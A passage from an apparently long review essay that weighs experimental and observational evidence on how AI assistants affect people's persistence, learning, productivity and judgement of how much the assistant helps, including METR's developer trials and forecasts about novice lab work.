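Someone repairing a failed piece of work also has to keep trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested persistence in three experiments with 1,222 people. (These are not the Liu and colleagues who planted errors in an assistant's answers.) People practised for about ten minutes, some of them with an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant already had the correct solution to each problem, so people could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

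| Experiment | Solved, after practice with AI | Solved, after practice without AI | Skipped, after practice with AI | Skipped, after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the top row is weak evidence. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. The rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the comparison group kept mainly its stronger members. If the excluded people had all taken the test and solved nothing, both groups would have scored about 55%. That is an extreme assumption, but many of the excluded people had struggled with much easier problems.

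The improved version fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the assistant appeared. Each group then lost about one person in eight, and the gap in solved problems shrank to 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from roughly 1 to 12. The difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. People who had practised with AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, and the others solved about 83%, so skipping probably explains only part of the gap.

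The reading experiment found clearer differences in both measures, although it counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. That makes sense, because nobody could read the passage that fast, but it means some "skips" were careless guesses.

People's pay didn't depend on their answers in any of the experiments. Losing a helpful assistant without warning may have made some of them less willing to work on the last three problems, even if they could still solve them. Someone with a failed experiment and weeks of work at stake might persist much longer. But a lasting drop in persistence would be especially harmful on a complex task, where finding the cause of a failure may take many attempts.

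In the improved fractions experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. Asking for hints may have helped, but some of the advantage could reflect who chose to ask for them, even though the groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start. People who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had access to one. Both of these groups had practised without AI, so the difference between them probably reflects who chose not to use the assistant.

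### Better practice scores and worse exam scores

The experiments on fractions and reading lasted 15 minutes. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school during ordinary mathematics lessons. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about 50 classrooms in autumn 2023 and had four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised as usual, some used an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4, and others used a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions.

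Students who practised with the open chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those who practised as usual, and students who used the guided tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, which students took without AI, the open chatbot group scored 17% lower than the usual-practice group. The guided tutor group did about as well as the usual-practice group. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) rightly treats this result as showing no harm but also failing to show any benefit.

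Practice scores therefore did not show what students had learned. The guided tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam results about the same. A school that looked only at practice scores would have considered both products great successes.

*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a trial in which Wiles and colleagues gave some management consultants GPT-4 for data-science tasks and gave others ordinary online resources. The consultants with GPT-4 did better work, but afterwards they knew no more than the others. That may be fine for someone who needs the work done only once, but it is less satisfactory if the same person later has to find out why the analysis is wrong.

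### Students who learned more with an assistant

Ordinary ChatGPT can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. The researchers let about half of them use AI and gave those students a ChatGPT account. Everyone took a short test straight afterwards, then another test and essay about a week later, all without AI.

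Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical student's score lies from the average). A week later they were still ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, but this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.068). Their second essays also got somewhat better marks, with similar uncertainty.

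The immediate gain is partly suspect, because students who'd had AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test by using outside resources. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this rule-breaking explains about a fifth of the gain. If they leave out the students who admitted it, the gain falls to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody seems to have broken the rules a week later, so the smaller gain measured then is more trustworthy in this respect.

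The researchers also read the ChatGPT logs. Most students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and their test scores were still somewhat higher than the comparison group's a week later. Students who had ChatGPT do the work for them handed in much better first essays, but this advantage had disappeared by the second session. Only about 9% of the AI users, or roughly six students, were in that group, so its results are very weak evidence.

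Weaker students may also have kept less of what they gained. In an earlier draft, Contractor and Reyes reported that students with low grades gained 0.40 standard deviations on an immediate test but only 0.03 a week later, while stronger students' gains grew. The experiment was too small to establish that the groups differed. If the pattern is real, an immediate test could make the assistant look most useful to the students who will retain the least.

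The positive average extends beyond one college. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised trials in which students used AI and then took a test without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Some trials tested ordinary chatbots and others tested special tutors, so the average doesn't apply to any particular product, but it makes it hard to argue that practising with AI generally harms learning.

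### Tutors that hold back the answer

Several of the good results come from assistants designed to teach. In a college physics course, Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, where students work through problems instead of only listening. Students with the tutor learned more in less time and felt more engaged, according to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. This is impressive because the alternative was a good class, not just a textbook. But we can infer little from it about ordinary chatbots, because the researchers built the tutor specifically to guide students through the material.

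In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues tested a programming tutor called LeetCoach on nine novices and ten more advanced students. LeetCoach asked questions and discussed why an approach might fail, but had instructions never to give a full solution, even if a student demanded one. Each student solved one problem without the tutor, a slightly harder one with it, and a final one without it. Both groups did better on the final problem than on the first, and the novices improved more.

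The LeetCoach study had no comparison group, so practice alone could have produced the improvement, especially since all three problems were on the same topic. Novices also had more room to improve. The tests weren't entirely free of AI, since the platform had a button that turned rough ideas into working Python, and the researchers describe only the chat tutor as limited to the middle problem. The study is a reasonable model for a larger trial, but its results can't show that novices learn more from a tutor than from working alone.

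Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four of them, steering students away from simply getting answers improved their later test scores. The gains ranged from 0.13 standard deviations for required note-taking to 0.78 for a structured series of prompts. Bastani and colleagues' guided tutor was in between, with a gain of 0.18 over the open chatbot.

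The other two experiments found no such improvement. In one, students with a specially designed tutor learned about as much as students with ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. Discouraging copying therefore isn't enough if students don't replace it with something more useful.

### What separates harm from benefit

The most important factor seems to be whether people still practise the skill the test requires. Someone who asks for an explanation of a fraction problem still has to do the arithmetic, unlike someone who asks for the answer. This fits the randomised comparisons fairly well. It also fits the results for developers, since those who asked only about concepts still had to deal with their own errors.

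It may also explain why the undergraduates gained from an ordinary chatbot. Their tests covered facts and ideas, which people can learn by reading a good explanation. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Debugging and arithmetic depend more on doing the work, so an explanation may be a poorer substitute for practice. No trial has tested this directly by giving the same people both kinds of task.

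Incentives and time may also matter. The undergraduates earned lottery tickets for correct test answers, and both groups spent about the same time studying. The developers received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could. People who want to finish quickly have a good reason to let an assistant do the work, and in ordinary life many will. Contractor and Reyes caution that their result doesn't mean widespread use of AI will increase learning, because students may spend the time they save on something else.

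Feedback could explain why customer-support workers seemed to keep some of their speed when their assistant was down. Tsipursky suggests that a worker who edits a suggested reply and sees how the customer reacts learns something that a student who copies a solution doesn't. This is plausible but untested. If it's true, novices in a laboratory would learn less this way, because their feedback is slow.

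The evidence on who benefits is more mixed. Among LeetCoach users, novices improved most. However, in a trial that Contractor and Reyes also describe, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. Experienced people may learn more from an assistant's draft because they can see what is good about it.

People can also get around a tutor that withholds answers by opening another chatbot. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. A novice with a deadline would presumably be even more tempted.

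### Minutes, weeks and years

Shen and Tamkin tested people immediately after practice, as did Liu and colleagues, so the differences they found might disappear by the next day. The differences might also grow if people who rely on an assistant get less practice every week. The undergraduate experiment followed people for a week after a single session. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a proposal for testing how well people judge claims after AI practice, recommends a delay of one to two weeks but warns that even this can't show whether effects last for months.

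Some evidence covers several years, but it is observational. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students solve by moving things on the screen. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent studying word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. High-school students showed a similar drop, and ten-year-olds showed none.

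On supervised tests, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same period. For example, students who had got 60% right would now get about 53% right. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless students were getting help. This is good evidence that many students used AI to avoid the work, and reasonable evidence that they learned less as a result.

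The evidence for the link to learning is weaker. The estimated drop on supervised tests is based on 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 44%. The study times and test results come from separate sets of records, and neither identifies who used AI. Rismanchian and colleagues therefore can't show that the students who rushed were the ones who later failed.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and linked their practice records to supervised, in-person contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with people who qualify for these contests using AI to add to their practice, while others use it to replace practice. But entrants qualify by skill, so the contests may select people who would have practised well anyway.

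Even a long trial could miss the skill that matters most for over-reliance, which is checking the assistant's work. A student who can solve fractions alone may still accept a wrong answer from an assistant without checking it, and the developers were tested on debugging with quiz questions rather than their own failed work. *Verification Learning Theory* proposes a closer measure, in which people judge new claims on unfamiliar topics months after practice and without the assistant. For a complex task, an even closer test would be to give people back a project they had completed with an assistant, with an error left in it, and see whether they could find and fix the error alone.

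## Self-estimates and forecasts: how large the help appears

People decide whether to check an assistant's work, or whether to practise without it, partly based on how much they think it helps. This is hard to judge because they can't see how they would have done on the same task without the assistant.

### Developers who thought they were faster

The clearest measured gap between perceived and actual help comes from METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected beforehand that AI would shorten tasks by 24%, and believed afterwards that it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually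 took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

These developers were experienced, and they used early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their expertise probably contributed to the slowdown, which seemed to be larger on the kinds of task they knew best. Several said AI was most useful for things they hadn't done before. The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI slows novices down, but better evidence that its help is hard to judge, since a novice who has never done the task unaided has even less to compare it with than these developers did.

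The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times. The researchers calculated the slowdown from times the developers had reported themselves, so what the developers believed at the end was inconsistent with their own records.

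### Better tools and higher estimates

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR calls this very weak evidence about the size of the effect. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks the true time savings are likely to be larger. That reasoning relies on developers' expectations, which were badly wrong the first time. However, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, suggests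 that these expectations now have some predictive value. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI.

If the returning developers really did save 18%, the belief in a 20% saving, which was very wrong in early 2025, would now be about right, even if nobody had become better at judging the saving.

People's estimates have kept rising too. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. Speed and value gains can differ because people use AI for things that wouldn't otherwise have been worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that didn't need one.

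METR's staff, most of whom presumably knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of added value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. But the survey can't show how much the typical respondent exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

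### Higher scores and even higher self-assessments

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied people closer to novices in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. They gave members of the public 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. In the second of two experiments, 245 people had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on every problem and 207 worked alone. The researchers offered both groups a bonus for estimating their own scores accurately.

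| | Correct out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without ChatGPT | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT improved people's scores by more than a third, and they thought they had done even better. But people without it overestimated their scores by just as much, so the title of Aalto University's press release about the study, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, goes further than this experiment supports. The study's first experiment did suggest that AI increased overconfidence, but its comparison group came from an older study by other researchers.

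In the first experiment, people using ChatGPT overestimated their scores much more than they overestimated its help, because they also overestimated how well they would have done alone. They thought they had solved 16.5 problems and would have solved 11.6 without it, a gain of about 4.9. The actual gain over the older comparison group was about 3.5, so they overestimated the help by about 1.4 problems.

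These self-assessments may mostly reflect what people thought of ChatGPT. In the first experiment, they guessed that it would have solved 17.7 problems by itself, but it averaged 13.65. According to Aalto University, most people rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and often copied the question in and accepted the answer. Someone who works this way can base an estimate on little besides their opinion of the assistant.

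People were also poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In the second experiment, those with ChatGPT had an average confidence of 86 out of 100 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more.

### Code that worked but wasn't secure

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues found that an assistant made people's work worse while making them feel better about it. They gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks with security risks, and let 33 of them use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code.

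The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. On one task, 36% of them left a database open to an attacker who typed commands in place of a name, compared with 7% of the group without it. Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Assistant users who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code.

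The study was small, and the difference in security across all tasks just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.056). The result on trust is weaker still. On the task with the widest gap in trust, only one person with the assistant wrote a secure answer, so the comparison depends on a single rating. People who already knew about security may also have been both more careful and more suspicious of the assistant. Codex is long obsolete, so the rates of insecure code are weak evidence about current assistants. The combination of worse work and greater confidence still matters because people who over-rely on an assistant would feel confident in work it had made worse.

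### Why the work feels faster than it is

People may judge how long something took partly by how hard it felt. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,691 people and 24 small tasks, such as simple arithmetic and editing a text. One group predicted that AI would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task. When others did the tasks, AI saved an average of 7.5 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

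People predicted their time working alone almost correctly (99 seconds, compared with an actual 94), but they expected a task to take 43 seconds with AI and it took 86. Just writing the prompt took about 49 seconds. The tasks did feel easier with AI, and reported effort fell from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, a related paper on 1,237 people, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest that this drop in effort may be one reason people misjudged the time. AI did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks in that study, so the impression that it was faster wasn't always wrong.

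The evidence for this explanation is mixed. One developer in METR's first trial said that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. When Yu and colleagues let people choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, perhaps because they chose it for tasks they found harder. After METR's first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which may have been sensible even if it made them slower, because ease is worth something in itself.

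A little experience with AI doesn't necessarily correct people's impression of how much it helps. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two without it, then let everyone choose whether to use it on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more convinced that it was faster.

Visible output can mislead in the same way. The developers in METR's first trial wrote 47% more code, relative to the task's expected length, when they could use AI. This difference could be due to chance (P = 0.16), but longer code would look like progress to the developer whether or not the task needed it.

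Errors often surface late or not at all. When the assistant gave one of Perry and colleagues' participants code that wouldn't run, the participant used the error message to work out what was missing, wrote tests, and submitted the answer once it passed them. The answer still had a security flaw, which had produced no error message. For a novice, being stuck is often the only sign that something needs checking, and *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent answers weaken this sign. This could help explain why people's confidence rose so much in the film-question experiments, where nearly all the advice was wrong. Seeing repeated failures does seem to lower trust, since the Active Site participants lost some of their faith in the assistants over eight weeks.

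### People who underestimated the help

Some people underestimate how much an assistant helps. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type, on 95 freelance programmers in 2022. Those who finished a simple web server with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for those who finished without it. Copilot users therefore saved 55.8% of the time, but participants estimated a gain of only 35%.

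This is weaker evidence of underestimation than it seems. The confidence interval for the saving runs from 21% to 89%, so 35% may have been about right. The programmers without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, also guessed 35% on average, so the estimates may have come from a general idea of what such a tool should do rather than from using it. The researchers worked at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and MIT, so some had a commercial interest in a large measured effect, though not in a low estimate from users.

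People can also underestimate themselves after using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test. Those who had practised with an ordinary AI assistant scored about half a question higher than they had predicted, and those who had practised without AI scored about one question higher. The differences between the study's five groups could easily be due to chance. People may also underrate an assistant, as they did the computer in Skitka's flight task.

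The direction of the error probably depends on the task. Copilot's users had a short, standard job and tests that showed when they had finished. METR's developers had long tasks in complicated projects, where it is easier to lose track of time spent on prompting and corrections. Novices on a complex task are in a situation closer to that of METR's developers, though nobody has compared the two kinds of task in one experiment.

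### What forecasters expected of novices

Outside observers can misjudge how much AI helps by more than the people doing the work. Before METR published the results of its first trial, economists predicted that AI would cut the developers' completion times by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar test on the Active Site trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. The group consisted of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table gives the median forecasts. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

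| | Internet only | With assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters underestimated how hard the work was and overestimated how much the assistants would help. The groups differed mainly in the first mistake. The virologists expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without an assistant, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. Even the superforecasters' medians imply a gain of 8 percentage points from the assistants, slightly more than the upper end of the trial's confidence interval. The ranking of the groups is uncertain because each had so few people.

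Benchmark scores made high forecasts reasonable. Righetti's post for METR notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a benchmark tests only the model's answers, while a novice has to notice the problem, describe it, accept the right answer and carry it out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 90% of well-described problems correctly, and that a novice describes the problem well 60% of the time, follows the right answer 70% of the time and carries it out successfully 50% of the time. The novice then solves 19% of problems, or 21% if the model improves to 99%. A better model might also raise the other rates, by handling vague questions or giving clearer instructions, but a benchmark that leaves the novice out can't measure this.

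Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because the trial tested only novices and its result was compatible with a fairly wide range of effects. The forecasters' median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with assistants and 5% without.

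The forecasters' new predictions for the trial may have moved too far. They expected 7% of novices with assistants to succeed in a repeat using 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%, but four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%, even before allowing for better models. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, which may explain some of the agreement.
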